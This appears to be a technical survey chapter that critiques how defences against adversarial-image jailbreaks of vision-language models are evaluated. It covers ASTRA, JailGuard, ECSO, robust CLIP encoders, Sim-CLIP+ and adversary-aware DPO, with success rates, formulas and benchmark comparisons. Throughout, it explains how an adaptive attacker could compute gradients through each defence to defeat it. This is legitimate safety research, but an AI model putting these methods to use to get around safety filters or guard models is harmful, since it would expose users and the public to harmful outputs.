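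Wu and colleagues also report results for AdvBench and the Anthropic prompts separately. For undefended MiniGPT-4, the success rate is 19.19% on AdvBench and 73.50% on the Anthropic prompts. At those rates, a test with 80% AdvBench prompts and 20% Anthropic prompts would give about 30%, and the reverse mix would give about 63%. A single figure for a mixed set is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the mix.

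### The clean-image control

The baseline for both scores comes from running the same prompts with ordinary images. Wang and colleagues measured it for all three models, without a defence:

| Model | Toxicity score, ordinary image | Toxicity score, attack at 16/255 | Difference | Jailbreak success, ordinary image | Jailbreak success, attack at 16/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.65 | 39.73 | 9.08 | 24.55% | 44.55% | 20.00 |
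| Qwen2-VL | 38.52 | 50.50 | 11.98 | 0.00% | 67.27% | 67.27 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.00 | 83.70 | 8.70 | 13.64% | 51.82% | 38.18 |

LLaVA's toxicity score under attack is 83.70, only 8.7 points higher than with an ordinary photograph. On Qwen2-VL, the attack accounts for the entire success rate of the jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak set-up is a more sensitive test of the images than the toxicity set-up for all three models, and by a wide margin for Qwen2-VL.

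The control also affects how a defence should be judged. Wang and colleagues tested self-reminder, a defence that adds a safety instruction to the prompt. On Qwen2-VL at 16/255, it cut the toxicity score from 50.50 to 30.47. That is below the 38.52 for ordinary images, so the reminder must have suppressed offensive language that had nothing to do with the attack. On the jailbreak prompts, the success rate was still 50.00% with the reminder, against a control of zero, so the toxicity result alone could overstate how well the reminder works against the attack.

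A full design tests ordinary and adversarial images, each with and without the defence. The main results tables of Wang and colleagues cover three of these four conditions, omitting the defended model with ordinary images and the same harmful prompts. Without that condition, one can't tell how much of a defence's improvement comes from resisting the adversarial pattern and how much from making the model more cautious in general. Both effects may be useful, but only resistance to the pattern supports a claim about adversarial images.

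It also helps to publish the result for each prompt, because totals don't show how many answers the attack made harmful. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to 27 of the 110 jailbreak prompts with ordinary images and to 49 under attack at 16/255. The attack could have produced harmful answers to anywhere from 22 of the other 83 prompts (27%), if all 27 were among the 49, to 49 of them (59%), if none were.

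Control results can be mistaken for attack results. Zhu and colleagues report testing the parts of their defence one by one on MiniGPT-4 under the unconstrained attack. The row with every part removed lists a toxicity score of 30.65. In their main table, however, 30.65 is the score for ordinary images, and the undefended model scores 52.12 under the unconstrained attack. The row may just contain the wrong baseline, but a reader who relied on it would misjudge how much the defence achieved.

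Wu and colleagues' main table doesn't include a row for ordinary images or a perturbation budget. It shows that their defence lowered the scores, but not how much of the original scores was due to an attack.

### Keeping prompts apart

In their main test, Wang and colleagues used separate prompts, so overfitting to the prompts could not raise the success rate. In their other test, with 55 instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench, they used the same instructions to make the images and to test them. The 12 pictures in that test were of other kinds, such as sketches and stripes. The undefended success rates with PGD at 16/255 were higher for every model:

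| Model | Separate prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.55% | 70.91% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.27% | 74.55% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.82% | 69.09% |

The pictures and the benchmark changed as well, so reuse of the prompts may explain only part of the gap.

Testing an image on the same prompts used to optimise it is sometimes reasonable, because an attacker who wants an answer to one request can optimise an image for exactly that request, and a defence should withstand this too. Testing on separate prompts measures how well the image works on requests it was not optimised for. A paper should state which it tested, because a defence may do well on one and badly on the other.

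### Pairing images with prompts

Wang and colleagues use 30 universal test images, each meant to work for every prompt, as in Qi and colleagues' attack. A tester could instead make a new image for every prompt, which usually gives the attacker a better chance but takes more computation. At 2,500 steps per image, 30 images take 75,000 steps per budget, and 110 images take 275,000.

*AMIA* (2025), a paper on another defence, pairs each of 20 PGD images with each of 52 AdvBench prompts, for 1,040 combinations. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a prompt happens to be paired with a strong or weak image. Testers can also count how many prompts succeed with at least one image, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve. If each of five images had an independent 20% chance of working on a prompt, at least one would work 67% of the time, whereas testing one random image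 per prompt would give an average success rate of 20%. Images made against the same model probably tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real gap would be smaller.

If the tester draws images at random, they should test the model on the same image-prompt pairs with and without the defence. Otherwise part of the difference in results may come from the draw.

### Decoding temperature

The temperature T controls how strongly a language model favours the most likely tokens. The model divides every logit by T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose it is choosing between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2. At a temperature of 1, the model starts the harmful answer in 12% of attempts. At 0.2, the gap grows to 10, and it does so about once in 22,000 attempts. A low temperature makes the more likely token even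 more likely, so it can also raise the attack's success rate if the image has given the harmful token the higher logit.

Many tests also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.9, if the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 0.9 or more, no other token can be sampled in its place. A risk of up to 10% per attempt would then appear as zero in the results.

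Wang and colleagues used p = 0.9 throughout, with a temperature of 1 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.2 for the other two models, so some of the difference between the models' results may come from sampling. Wu and colleagues set MiniGPT-4's temperature to 1.2, which makes their MiniGPT-4 figures slightly harder to compare with the earlier ones. A single answer per prompt is a noisy measurement at any temperature above zero. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) repeats each prompt ten times in one of its tests and averages the results.

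### Tuning on separate data

Most defences have at least one adjustable setting, and a developer who picks it by looking at test results will report a rate that is too low. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of their defence on the 25 validation images, with 50 toxicity prompts and 110 jailbreak prompts that do not appear in the test. They weighed the defence's performance against the model's usefulness, since a very strong setting could spoil ordinary answers.

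The test still gives Wang and colleagues' defence some advantages. In the main comparison, they built a separate version of the defence for each budget, using adversarial images made with that budget. They made these images from the same kinds of photograph, and with the same attack, as the test images. Nobody defending a real system would know an attacker's budget in advance. Wang and colleagues also ran tests in which the budget or the type of attack differed from the one used to build the defence, and these are better evidence of how it would handle unexpected attacks.

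The score should also be independent of the defence. Wu and colleagues train their defence with a reward that falls as a toxicity classifier's rating rises, and they report toxicity with Detoxify. The classifier in the reward appears to be Detoxify too, because they name the reward after it and cite it as the source of their toxicity measure. If so, the defence may have learned to avoid what Detoxify detects, and a lower score would be weaker evidence that the text is less offensive. Their jailbreak figures don't have this problem, because they come from the HarmBench classifier.

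### MMJ-Bench: one pipeline for many attacks and defences

Readers can't compare results when every paper picks its own prompts, models and judge. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests six attacks and four defences on six open models, using the same four steps throughout: collecting data, making the attack inputs, generating answers and evaluating them. Some of the attacks use perturbed images and others use structured ones.

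| | Wang and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in the test | 110, from AdvBench and Anthropic | 200, from HarmBench |
| Universal adversarial images | 30 per budget | 1 per budget |
| Model used to make them | The target itself | A different model |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 |
| Ordinary-image control in the main results | Yes | No |

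The choice of source model matters most to readers interested in white-box attacks. Weng and colleagues measured transfer, making their universal images on MiniGPT-4 and testing them on the other models. For the test on MiniGPT-4 itself, they made the images on InstructBLIP, another open model. On Qwen-VL, an older relative of Qwen2-VL, their image with a budget of 16/255 succeeded on 13% of the prompts according to the HarmBench classifier. This result can't show that Qwen-VL would resist an image made with its own gradients.

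The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the judge. For FigStep, an attack that displays the request as text in a picture, the average success rate over the six models was 51.7% according to GPT-4 and 25.1% according to the HarmBench classifier. For the 16/255 images, the rates were much closer, at 41.5% and 36.5%. Weng and colleagues suspect that models often describe a picture's harmful content without carrying out the request, and that GPT-4 counts this as harmful while the classifier may not. The two judges also rank different attacks as the most effective overall.

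This affects papers that reuse only part of the ASTRA protocol. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which proposes a defence against images that carry hidden instructions, makes its jailbreak images the way Wang and colleagues do. It evaluates responses with HarmBench's method but uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its success rates may differ from the earlier ones just because the judge changed.

A success rate can also be low because the model did not understand the task. Weng and colleagues found that InstructBLIP often repeated the text in FigStep's pictures, and that MiniGPT-4 apologised for being unable to generate an image. They measured usefulness with MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, before and after adding each defence. Wang and colleagues also used MM-Vet, along with a multiple-choice test and 250 harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse. *OmniSafeBench-MM*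 (2025), a more recent benchmark, supplements the success rate with scores for harmfulness and alignment, which describe an answer in more detail than a yes or no verdict.

Weng and colleagues also had to adapt some defences to make them comparable. JailGuard, for example, only detects attacks and doesn't specify what the model should do next, so they made the model refuse whenever JailGuard flagged an input. They could then compute a success rate.

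Running every defence in one pipeline also avoids the need to copy baseline figures from earlier papers. In Zhu and colleagues' main table, the figures for ordinary images, undefended models and earlier defences match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place. Because the answers are sampled randomly, a new run would almost never reproduce so many figures exactly, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them. Copying saves computation, but the comparison is fair only if the new defence was tested on the same images, prompts and pairings as the old ones.

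## Defences that change the input, the image encoder or the training

A defence can change the image before it reaches the model, change the answer before it reaches the user, or change the model's weights. A tester most needs to know how the defence affects the attacker's gradient. Some defences leave every step from pixels to answer differentiable, so an attacker can run PGD on the defended model just as on the original. Others add random steps, or steps with no useful derivative, such as writing out a caption. If an attack stalls at one of those steps, images that get past the defence may still exist.

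### Diffusion purification

Purification is meant to remove the adversarial pattern before the image reaches the encoder. DiffPure, a widely used version, adds random noise to the image and then runs a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The noise should obscure the adversarial pattern, and the diffusion model should then rebuild the image without it. More noise removes more of the pattern, but also more of the image's detail.

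*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) tested DiffPure on two versions of LLaVA with 100 toxic prompts. On the version built on Llama-2-13B, DiffPure at the higher of two noise levels cut the share of answers with any toxic content from 62% to 33% under an attack at 128/255, but only from 43% to 38% at 16/255. The test had no control with ordinary images, so the attack may not have caused all of the remaining toxic answers.

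Hossain and Imteaj used LLaVA with Llama-2-13B to make one adversarial image for each of two perturbation budgets. They tested every defence against the same two images and did not adapt the attack to each defence.

CIDER, another defence, detects attacks by using a diffusion model to remove noise from the image in 350 iterations. It measures how similar the image and the question are in meaning before and after, and flags the image if the similarity drops too far. An image optimised on harmful text should lose more similarity than an ordinary one.

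Purification makes the gradient vary each time the same image is processed, but doesn't remove it. Each denoising step is a neural network with a derivative, so an attacker can differentiate through the whole chain, though hundreds of steps take a lot of memory and time. An attacker can't get a useful gradient from CIDER's final yes-or-no decision, but can get one from the similarity score behind it.

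### JailGuard: comparing answers to altered images

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) alters an input several times at random, has the model answer each variant, and checks whether the answers agree. For images, the default method picks rotation, blurring or posterisation (reducing the number of colour levels) for each variant. The check relies on the idea that adversarial images are fragile, so an attack may work for some variants and fail for others, while an ordinary question should get similar answers each time.

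To compare N answers, JailGuard turns each one into a vector and computes the similarity S(i, k) of every pair. It divides each row of similarities by its sum, which gives a set of proportions Q_i for answer i. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ:

D(i, j) = Σₖ Q_i(k) · log( Q_i(k) / Q_j(k) )

JailGuard flags the input as an attack if any of these values exceeds a threshold. It also flags the input if every answer is a refusal, because identical refusals would otherwise look like consistent answers to a harmless question.

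If each pair among three answers has a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence is about 0.004. If the third answer's similarity to the other two drops to 0.3, the largest divergence rises to about 0.64. JailGuard's threshold for images on MiniGPT-4 is 0.025, so it would flag only the second case.

Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard is 82.90% accurate on image inputs. They tested it on 200 gradient-based attacks, 200 attacks with text in the picture, and 600 harmless inputs, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 60% accurate. The competing methods were between 61.5% and 70.7% accurate, so JailGuard's lead looks more impressive than its absolute score. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether missed attacks or false alarms were more common. If all the errors were missed attacks, JailGuard would have missed 43% of the attacks, and if they were all false alarms, it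 would have flagged 28.5% of the harmless inputs.

They chose the mix of alterations using 70% of the same dataset and warn that the defence may not perform as well on unseen attacks. All the attack images had already worked against undefended MiniGPT-4. They analysed adaptive attacks only for two methods of altering text, so the image results cover only attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

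JailGuard never checks whether the answers are harmful, so an adaptive attacker can aim for an image that produces the same harmful answer after every rotation and blur. Such an image would pass as an ordinary input. Rotation and blurring have usable derivatives once the random amount is known, but posterisation, which rounds colour values, and the comparison of written answers do not. The attacker can still average gradients over many random alterations to look for an image that works after most of them.

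JailGuard also takes a lot of compute, because with eight variants the model has to write eight extra answers for each question. Zhang and colleagues found that using four variants did not make detection much worse.

### ECSO: replacing a suspect image with text

ECSO takes the image away when the model's first answer looks harmful. Gou, Chen and colleagues developed it in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) after testing five models on 1,110 malicious questions paired with harmless pictures. Four gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but all five did so nearly every time without them. An image can evidently weaken refusals without any gradient-based changes.

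ECSO works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the image in words, with the question in mind.
4. The model answers again from the description alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

On pictures that combined a generated scene with harmful text, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5's average share of harmless answers across eight categories of request from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but the rows of its table and its stated gain of 37.6 points both give 48.8%.) Gou and colleagues left out five other categories because text-only models also did badly on them. ECSO depends on the underlying language model's refusals, so it can't help much where those are weak.

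With ECSO, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmless answers to 91.8% of the 1,110 malicious questions. The rate was still 85.6% when Gou and colleagues kept the image in the last step, alongside its description. Removing the image therefore explains only a small part of the gain on this test. The rest must come from the description and the instruction to be harmless.

ECSO wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless questions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and scores on general tests hardly changed. Every answer needs at least one extra check, and if an answer is flagged, the model has to generate text two more times.

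The two main safety tests contain no gradient-based images, so they don't show how ECSO would handle an adversarial image, fixed or adaptive. The description in the third step is ordinary text, and no gradient passes through the choice of its words. But the model normally receives the image when it judges its own answer in the second step, and for a given answer, the probability of the verdict "not harmful" is a differentiable function of the pixels. An attacker could therefore optimise the image to affect both the answer and the verdict, and a proper test of ECSO would have to attack both.

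### Safety reminders and guard models

A self-reminder, a safety instruction added to the prompt, adds only a few tokens and needs no training. It introduces no random or non-differentiable step, so an attacker can still compute the gradient simply by including the reminder in the text. Testing a reminder only with fixed images is therefore hard to justify.

AdaShield uses another language model to refine the reminder. Its designers intended it for structured images, not for perturbed ones.

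A guard model is a separate classifier that blocks harmful inputs or answers. One of the systems Zhang and colleagues compared combines a commercial content filter with two other tools that check text for harmful requests. In the jailbreak set-up, the written prompt is openly harmful, so a guard that checks only the prompt could block the attack whatever the image contained. That would be useful protection, but it would not show whether the vision-language model itself resists the image.

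A guard that checks only the answer doesn't receive the image, so the attacker has to get the model to write something harmful that the guard lets through. No gradient passes from the guard's score back to the image, because the words in between are sampled. If the guard also takes the image as input, its score has a gradient with respect to the pixels, and an attacker who has the guard's weights can add that score to the attack's objective.

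If the same classifier blocks answers during the test and judges them afterwards, the residual attack success is zero by construction.

### Robust image encoders

A developer can also train the image encoder to give nearly the same output for an image and its adversarial version. Most of this work is on CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP with its weights frozen, so the developer can replace it with a robust version without changing the language model.

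TeCoA, an earlier method, trained CLIP to classify adversarial images correctly using the labels in ImageNet. This made CLIP more robust but distorted its output for things outside those labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE that needs no labels. Croce and Hein, who designed Auto-PGD, are among the authors. FARE's objective is

minimise over φ: Σᵢ max ‖ φ(zᵢ) − φ₀(xᵢ) ‖²

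with every colour value of zᵢ within ε of the original image xᵢ

Here φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the encoder being trained. The inner maximum is the attack, which uses ten steps of PGD to search for the altered image zᵢ whose output from φ is furthest from φ₀'s output for xᵢ. The outer minimum adjusts the weights of φ to reduce that distance. Because φ is trained to match the original encoder's outputs, the language model should still work with it.

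The training takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP from scratch. Schlarmann and colleagues used perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. For most of their tests, they attacked the defended model, making new images against LLaVA with the robust encoder in place.

Those attacks still did serious damage within the training budget. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 102.4 on a captioning test with ordinary images (higher is better) and 40.9 under a new attack at 4/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues instead reused images made against the original LLaVA at the same budget, it scored 105.3, so a test with only those images would have made the defence look perfect. The attacks used a random sample of 500 images, which may be why 105.3 is slightly above the score for ordinary images.

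The robust encoder also makes LLaVA worse at ordinary tasks. Its average score over two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 with the original CLIP to 71.1 with FARE trained at 2/255, 65.0 with FARE at 4/255, and 55.2 with TeCoA at 4/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) returns to using text to guide this kind of training, to make CLIP a more robust image classifier.

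### Beyond the training budget

Most jailbreak tests use budgets of 16/255 or more, at least four times the budget of the training. Schlarmann and colleagues made new images at these larger budgets with Qi and colleagues' attack, separately for each encoder. These are the numbers of harmful answers to 40 prompts:

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
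| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With FARE, the attack at 16/255 added 2 harmful answers, compared with 12 for the original encoder. At 64/255 it added 10, compared with 24. The protection extended well past the training budget and then weakened. FARE didn't help with the 12 to 14 prompts that LLaVA answered harmfully without any attack, because making the encoder robust doesn't train the language model to refuse.

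Training against attacks at one budget should also give some protection against attacks at larger budgets. For small changes, an attack's effect is roughly the budget multiplied by the slope of the objective. If training reduces the slope to a quarter, an attack at 16/255 has about the same effect as one at 4/255 had before. This approximation becomes less reliable as the budget grows, and the training did not include attacks at those larger budgets.

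Such training also has a limit. At 128/255, a mid-grey pixel can take any value from black to white, so an attacker starting from a grey image can draw almost any picture. An encoder that gave the same output for all of these pictures would not distinguish between them, so the language model itself has to refuse when attacks are this large.

Schlarmann and colleagues call their jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. Their results from another test, in which they tried to make LLaVA produce one exact sentence, support this caution. Against the original encoder, Auto-PGD succeeded every time with 10,000 steps but much less often with 500. Against the encoder trained with FARE at 4/255, even the 10,000-step attack failed in all 150 attempts at 4/255.

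### Sim-CLIP

Sim-CLIP is a similar method, and Hossain and Imteaj's Sim-CLIP+ applies it to jailbreak attacks. It passes an image and its adversarial version through the same encoder and makes their outputs point in the same direction. If a is the output for the adversarial image and b the output for the ordinary one, the loss is

L = −½ · [ cos(a, stop(b)) + cos(b, stop(a)) ]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and stop means that training treats that vector as a constant. Each output moves towards the other in turn. Without this device, the encoder could reach the lowest possible loss by giving the same output for every image.

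Unlike FARE's loss, this loss does not tie the new encoder to the original CLIP. The cosine also ignores the length of a vector, which Schlarmann and colleagues criticised in TeCoA because vision-language models use the full vector. The damage seems small in practice. Sim-CLIP+ raised one captioning score from 121.9 to 122.3 and lowered another from 118.9 to 115.3, and both question-answering scores rose slightly.

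The version tested below was trained using PGD with ten steps and a budget of 4/255. The figures are average toxicity scores (lower is better) on 100 prompts, with one image per budget. "Llama" and "Vicuna" are the two language models used in LLaVA.

| Defence | Llama, 16/255 | Llama, 128/255 | Vicuna, 16/255 | Vicuna, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| JailGuard | 15.0 | 16.4 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
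| DiffPure, less noise | 18.8 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| DiffPure, more noise | 17.4 | 15.2 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| FARE | 21.0 | 15.2 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| Sim-CLIP+ | 14.1 | 14.2 | 21.8 | 23.4 |

With Llama, the score for Sim-CLIP+ is almost the same at both budgets, although the larger budget is eight times the smaller one and 32 times the training budget. Hossain and Imteaj made the attack images on an undefended model and never optimised them against Sim-CLIP+, so the images had probably stopped working. Testing with a fixed attack can mislead, as the captioning result for FARE shows. A fixed attack did no damage to FARE's score, but a new one lowered the score by 60%.

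Small differences in the table also deserve little weight. Each average combines six types of toxicity with a seventh column for answers that show any of them. In four rows at 16/255, the share of "toxic" answers is larger than the share showing any toxicity, which is impossible. The undefended Llama average at 16/255 should be 21.4 when calculated from the values in its row. FARE would then be slightly better than no defence, not slightly worse, as the paper reports.

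In a second test, Hossain and Imteaj made attack images on MiniGPT-4 and paired them with 25 harmful instructions. Sim-CLIP+ reduced the attack success rate from 28.0% to 15.0% with Llama and from 34.0% to 19.3% with Vicuna. It was less effective against images that combined harmful text, generated scenes and perturbations. For violent requests to the Llama version, it reduced the success rate of these combined attacks from 84.0% to 64.1%.

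Robust encoders add no random or non-differentiable step, so an adaptive attack needs no special technique. Hossain and Imteaj say their training works partly by "effectively obfuscating gradients", which they count as a strength. A tester should treat that as a warning sign of gradient masking and also try attacks that don't depend on the gradient.

### Safety training with adversarial images

Adversarial training can also target the refusal directly. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) adds an image attack to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a harmful request t with image x, the better answer is a refusal y⁺ and the worse one is a harmful answer y⁻.

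In each round, an inner attack uses PGD to find the change δ, within the budget, that makes the harmful answer most likely:

δ* = the δ that maximises log p(y⁻ | x + δ, t)

This is the same objective an attacker would use. The outer step then updates the weights to reduce the preference loss on the altered image:

L = −log σ( β · [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] )

r(y) = log p(y | x + δ*, t) − log p_ref(y | x, t)

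Here p_ref is the probability under a reference model whose weights stay fixed, β sets how strongly the loss responds, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score r(y) measures how much more likely the answer y is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The loss is low when the refusal has a higher score than the harmful answer.

Suppose β is 0.1, and r is 2 for the refusal and −3 for the harmful answer. The loss is then 0.47. If an altered image changes these scores to −1 and 4, the loss rises to 0.97, which gives that image more weight in training. Ordinary DPO doesn't train on the altered image, so it would not correct for this change.

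The first step is adversarial training, which teaches the reference model to refuse harmful requests that come with altered images. The training also includes ordinary questions to keep the model useful. Weng, Lou and colleagues used 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples.

They tested LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on 200 requests from HarmBench. One attack used a universal image, and the other made a separate image for each request. These are the attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, along with two measures of general usefulness:

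| Training | Universal image | One image per request | MM-Vet | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 64.5% | 84.0% | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 19.0% | 76.0% | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 12.0% | 33.0% | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| DPO with adversarial reference model only | 2.5% | 1.0% | 23.3 | 47.7 |
| Full Adversary-Aware DPO | 5.0% | 0.5% | 24.2 | 48.2 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the adversarially trained reference model, which on its own did slightly better against the universal image than the full method did. On LLaVA-1.6, the full method reduced both success rates to zero.

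The loss of usefulness is larger than the "slight trade-off" the paper describes. LLaVA-1.5 lost about 19% of its score on both general tests in the table, and LLaVA-1.6 lost about 24% on LLaVABench. Some of this loss may come from refusing harmless questions, since the paper suggests the model has become more conservative. LLaVA-1.5's score on a multiple-choice test rose from 32.7 to 33.7, so that test didn't show the loss.

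The model remains fully differentiable after this training, so a tester can run PGD on the new weights. Weng, Lou and colleagues describe both attacks as white-box, but they don't make clear whether they made new images for each trained model or reused images made for the original. A success rate of 0.5% would be strong evidence if the images were new, but much weaker evidence if they were reused. The attack used in training was also PGD, and the training and test requests came from related HarmBench collections, so the method might do worse against a different attack or an unfamiliar type of request.

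Weng, Lou and colleagues also tried an inner attack that perturbs the language model's internal vectors instead of the pixels. The full method worked about as well, with a 2.0% attack success rate for separate images. Without the adversarial reference model, the rate rose to 31.5%, compared with 8.5% when the inner attack perturbed pixels. A defence trained against one kind of perturbation may not transfer well to another.

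### Four defences in one pipeline

MMJ-Bench tests JailGuard, CIDER, AdaShield and VLGuard with the same prompts and judge. VLGuard is a set of safe instruction-and-answer examples for fine-tuning, without any adversarial images. For JailGuard, Weng and colleagues used only rotation, by up to 180 degrees. These are the average attack success rates over the models tested, according to the HarmBench classifier, with the rate before the defence on the left of each arrow:

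| Defence | Models | Perturbed image, 16/255 | Perturbed image, unconstrained | FigStep (text in the picture) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 4 | 33.1% → 2.6% | 32.1% → 2.6% | 31.3% → 8.5% | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| CIDER | 6 | 36.5% → 4.3% | 39.8% → 2.8% | not tested | 0.30 → 0.19 |
| JailGuard | 6 | 36.5% → 24.1% | 39.8% → 25.9% | 25.1% → 12.0% | 0.30 → 0.19 |
| AdaShield | 6 | not tested | not tested | 25.1% → 0.9% | 0.30 → 0.30 |

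CIDER stopped most of the perturbed images but lowered the average MM-Vet score by more than a third. JailGuard lowered the score by about as much and stopped far fewer attacks. On the smaller MiniGPT-4, JailGuard cut the score from 0.23 to 0.04, probably because it refused many ordinary questions. JailGuard detects attacks by comparing the model's answers to altered copies of an input, but turning a picture upside down can change the right answer to a question about it, and MiniGPT-4 may vary its answers a good deal anyway.

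The results behind these averages also differ widely between models. AdaShield left the average MM-Vet score almost unchanged, but halved LLaVA-1.5's score, from 0.31 to 0.15. VLGuard reduced the success rate of every attack to zero on both versions of LLaVA, but on Qwen-VL it reduced FigStep's success rate only from 42% to 33%.

With CIDER, 12.0% of attacks at a budget of 64/255 still succeeded, several times the rate in the unconstrained test. Each budget was tested with only one image, so the difference may reflect the image more than the budget.

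The comparison used the same perturbed images, generated on a different model, with and without each defence, so the ranking of the defences could change under an adaptive attack. VLGuard would be the easiest to retest this way, because fine-tuning still lets an attacker compute the full gradient.

VLGuard's perfect score on LLaVA-1.5 is open to some doubt. When Weng, Lou and colleagues tested the same model with a separate image for each request, 76.0% of attacks still succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. They used a smaller training set than VLGuard, which may account for part of the gap. But their attack was also much closer than VLGuard's test to what someone with the model's weights could do.

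## Defences that steer activations, and the success rates they report

Activation steering edits the model's internal vectors while the model writes its answer, and leaves the image, the encoder and the weights unchanged. It takes almost no extra time. On Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues measured 27.98 milliseconds per token with their steering defence, ASTRA, compared with 27.43 without any defence and 245.42 with JailGuard, another defence.

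The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation. Steering relies on the finding that some directions in the space of activations go along with certain kinds of behaviour. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount of a harmful direction v from every activation h:

h′ = h − α · v/‖v‖

where α sets the strength. This changes the activations for harmless questions just as much as for harmful ones, so a setting strong enough to stop attacks tends to spoil ordinary answers. ASTRA and its successors differ mainly in how they find the harmful direction and how they limit the damage.

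### How ASTRA finds the harmful direction

An adversarial image of a lizard still shows a lizard, so its activations mix the attack with the picture's content. ASTRA tries to separate the two by finding the image tokens that do most to produce the harmful answer. It does this in four steps:

1. It masks image tokens at random and measures how likely the model is to begin complying with a harmful instruction. If g is a list of ones (token kept) and zeros (token masked), the measurement is f(g) = log p(r | masked image, t), where r is an affirmative opening and t the instruction. ASTRA tries 96 random maskings.
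2. It fits a linear model to these measurements, f(g) ≈ b + w₁g₁ + … + w_m g_m. The weight wⱼ estimates how much token j contributes to compliance.
3. It masks the 15 tokens with the largest weights and records how the activation changes. For this step the user's question is empty, so that the difference doesn't depend on one particular instruction.
4. It averages the differences over N pairs of original and masked images:

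v = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ) − a(mask(xᵢ)) ]

Here a(x) is the activation of the last input token at one middle layer, which is layer 14 in Qwen2-VL and layer 20 in the two larger models.

In the second step, 96 measurements can't determine a weight for each of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works well if only a few tokens matter. Fifteen selected tokens are under 3% of LLaVA's image tokens but almost half of MiniGPT-4's 32, so the selection can't isolate the attack as sharply on MiniGPT-4.

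Rebuilding the defence for a new model includes making 16 adversarial images, which takes 40,000 gradient steps. The maskings then take about 4,600 forward passes, with three instructions for each image. Wang and colleagues say the construction takes little compute, but that is true only of the maskings.

### Subtracting the direction in proportion

ASTRA applies the vector only to newly generated tokens, and only as far as the current activation points in the harmful direction:

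h′ = h − α · max( cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0 ) · v/‖v‖

The calibration activation h₀ is an average over answers about 21 ordinary images. Subtracting it matters because activations tend to cluster far from the origin, so they all form similar angles with v.

Suppose v is (1, 0), h₀ is (6, 8) and α is 1. An ordinary activation of (5, 9) differs from h₀ by (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with v. The max(·, 0) term changes this to zero, so the activation stays the same. An adversarial activation of (9, 12) differs from h₀ by (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.6 with v. The activation's length is 15, so ASTRA subtracts 0.6 × 15 = 9 from its first coordinate and leaves (0, 12). If h₀ were zero, the cosines would be 0.49 and 0.6, and ASTRA would reduce the first coordinate of the ordinary activation to zero as well.

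Without the max term, a negative cosine would also flip the sign of the correction, and ASTRA would push the activation towards the harmful direction v.

It does not switch the defence off for all harmless inputs, however. Since h₀ is an average of ordinary activations, their deviations from it must cancel out, and some will point slightly towards v. The small cosine protects ordinary answers in those cases, but it has to be quite small because Wang and colleagues use α between 5 and 15. With α = 7, a cosine of 0.1 moves the activation by 70% of its length.

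The side effects look mild. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability, Qwen2-VL's score went from 49.13 to 48.66, LLaVA-1.5's from 32.62 to 30.55 and MiniGPT-4's from 19.40 to 20.62. None of the models complied with fewer of the 250 harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse.

### ASTRA against fixed images

These are the results at 16/255 from the main tests, which use the fixed images described earlier. The two baselines marked "text" are steering vectors that Wang and colleagues built from text alone, one from pairs of refusing and complying answers and the other from written jailbreak prompts.

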